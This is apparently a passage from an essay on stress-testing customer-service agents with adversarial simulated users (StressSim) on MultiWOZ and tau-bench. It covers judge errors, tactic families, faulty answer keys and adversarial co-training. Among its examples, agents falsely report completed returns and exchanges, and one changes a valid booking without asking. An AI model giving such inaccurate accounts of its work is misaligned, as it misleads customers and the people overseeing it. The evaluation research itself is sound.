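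The detailed figures are more reassuring. They imply that the judge found a missing fact in 13 of the 100 conversations, and that one annotator agreed in 3 of these cases and the other in 8. Neither annotator found a missing fact in the 87 conversations that the judge had passed on this point. The judge's mistakes were all rejections, which discard usable conversations but don't lead to the agent being blamed unfairly.

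The judge's overall verdicts were wrong in both directions. By the same arithmetic, it accepted 51 conversations as valid, of which one annotator rejected 5 and the other 3, or 6% to 10%. If such errors made the agent fail in a random tenth of accepted conversations, a pass^4 of 0.320 would fall to about 0.21. The observed fall was to 0.100, so undetected errors probably don't explain all of it. But the search favours any conversation that gets past the judge and makes the agent fail, so errors may be more common in StressSim's conversations than in the sample.

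A more basic weakness is that the judge, the model that assesses the five kinds of behaviour, gets the conversation but not the hidden goal, according to the instructions in the paper's appendix. It has to decide whether the user is still pursuing "the assigned task goal" without knowing what that is, so it can notice a departure from the goal only if the customer contradicts herself. The check on needed facts doesn't solve this problem, because a customer who asks for a refund to her card and later accepts store credit has still mentioned the card. The annotators used the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement doesn't establish whether the goal changed.

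### Which tactics change the goal?

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort the tactics in the final planner instructions into eight families. One set of instructions can use tactics from several families. The last column shows when each tactic would become unfair.

| Tactic | MultiWOZ | τ-bench | Unfair if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a detail, fallback or later request | 48% | 34% | The user hides it even when asked |
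| Referring to earlier facts instead of repeating them | 50% | 0% | The user won't clear up an ambiguous reference |
| Asking for a ranked or relative option | 36% | 0% | The goal requires a different option |
| Probing whether something is available, authorised or done | 24% | 8% | The questions use up the agent's steps |
| Combining several items or actions | 0% | 18% | The combination isn't in the goal |
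| Changing or withholding intent at confirmation | 6% | 14% | The change isn't in the goal |
| Ordering requests so that an early action blocks a later one | 0% | 8% | The user hides the later request when asked |
| Typos and fragments | 10% | 0% | The user never supplies the missing part |

The order of requests can matter, as it does for Mei Davis. Her instructions tell her to mention the return of her water bottle and the exchange together. Suppose a planner has her ask for the exchange alone and bring up the bottle afterwards. An agent that makes the exchange can no longer reach the target. If the agent first asks whether she wants anything else and she mentions the bottle, the test is still fair. If she says no, she has in effect given up half of her goal.

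A simulated user who changes their mind at the last moment can be a very good test if the task's author planned the change. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for tool-using agents, describes a τ²-bench customer who asks to return an office chair and then decides to exchange it. One agent processed the return before she confirmed it, and the shop's software rejected the exchange. Another agent waited for her answer and passed. An end-state check usually can't detect that an agent acted without confirmation, but in this task doing so leaves the database in the wrong state because the customer changes her mind.

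Adding a change of mind that isn't in the goal contradicts the goal. The target still records the customer's original wish, so an agent that does what the customer now wants will fail. Withholding consent for a turn or two is harmless because the agent can wait. Sharma and colleagues group both behaviors in one family and don't report how often each occurs.

One of their MultiWOZ examples shows a less obvious lapse. The user books a restaurant table for six on Sunday, then asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?", meaning a train but not mentioning one. GPT-5.4-nano moves the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00 and reports the change. The agent should not have changed a valid booking without asking, but the user says nothing about the lost table and goes on to ask about trains. A customer who still wanted to eat on Sunday would have objected, and the agent could have restored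 the booking.

In another example, the agent is plainly at fault, however difficult the user was. Isabella Johansson wants to return a kettle and a keyboard but keep a pet bed. Kimi K2.6 repeatedly tells her that it has submitted the return, though it has only looked up her account and orders.

### One chair, three right answers

The third published example again uses the office chair, with StressSim playing Mei Davis. She first asks to return the chair, then to exchange it "for the same item". The agent, GPT-5.4-nano, lists eleven replacements and gives the number of a black leather chair as an example of how to reply. Mei picks that chair and confirms. The agent reports success, but its call names her old chair as both the item to exchange and the replacement.

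*SABER* marked this same call as wrong in the original answer key and put a different chair in the target. In the run *Trajectory2Gym* describes, the customer chose a grey chair and passed, so that version's target presumably contains the grey chair.

Sharma and colleagues don't state which version they used. Under the original key, the agent's mistake would have produced the target database. If the target contained *SABER*'s chair or the grey one, an agent that made exactly the exchange Mei confirmed would have failed too. The agent's false report is a real fault, but the end-state check could have measured it only if the target contained the black chair.

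Known errors probably affect other tasks too. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, so a 50-task test must include the 24 that Princeton lists as faulty in the original version. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (March 2025) had already corrected 18 of the 115 shop tasks. In several of them, the answer key required a specific reason for cancelling an order, but the customer's text gave none.

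A wrong key lowers scores with both the standard user and StressSim, so it can't by itself explain the gap between them. A vague goal can explain the gap because, if the goal doesn't specify which of two credit cards to use, the planner can have the customer choose the one that isn't in the key. The search rewards any tactic that leads to such choices.

This is probably not the main source of StressSim's effect, however. *SABER* found vague instructions more often in the airline tasks than in the shop tasks, yet success rates fell less in the airline tasks. The comparison is rough, because the airline scores started lower and had less room to fall. A cleaner test would run the search only on tasks whose goals determine every choice the database records.

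### Training user and agent against each other

A developer could also train the simulated user and the agent together, so that the user becomes more difficult as the agent improves. To keep this fair, the developer would need to confirm that the agent can still succeed with each new user. Replaying a stored solution wouldn't show this, because the replay involves no conversation. No published system seems to combine this kind of training with an explicit requirement that the agent can still succeed.

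*EAU* comes closest. Its coding agent, such as Claude Code, reads the logs while another agent is training, and edits the simulated user, the rewards and the training settings. It can change when the user reveals information, both to repair faults and to expose the agent's remaining weaknesses. Each edit must pass an "integrity gate" before it takes effect. Agents trained this way scored about 15% higher overall than those trained with the best earlier method. *EAU* lists unreachable tasks among the faults that make training unreliable, but the method it describes has no rule that a task must remain solvable after an edit. It also doesn't reward the user for making the agent fail, so the user has less incentive to make the task impossible than in a direct contest.

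Difficult customers can also be useful in ordinary training, without such a contest. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on conversations with their difficult customers, and it served all four kinds better than a model trained only on conversations with cooperative ones. Their difficult customers repeat any information lost when a message breaks off, so the agent eventually gets everything it needs. But in *Not Every User Says It All*, parts of the customer's replies never reach the agent and asking again recovers little, so even an agent that makes no mistakes can fail.
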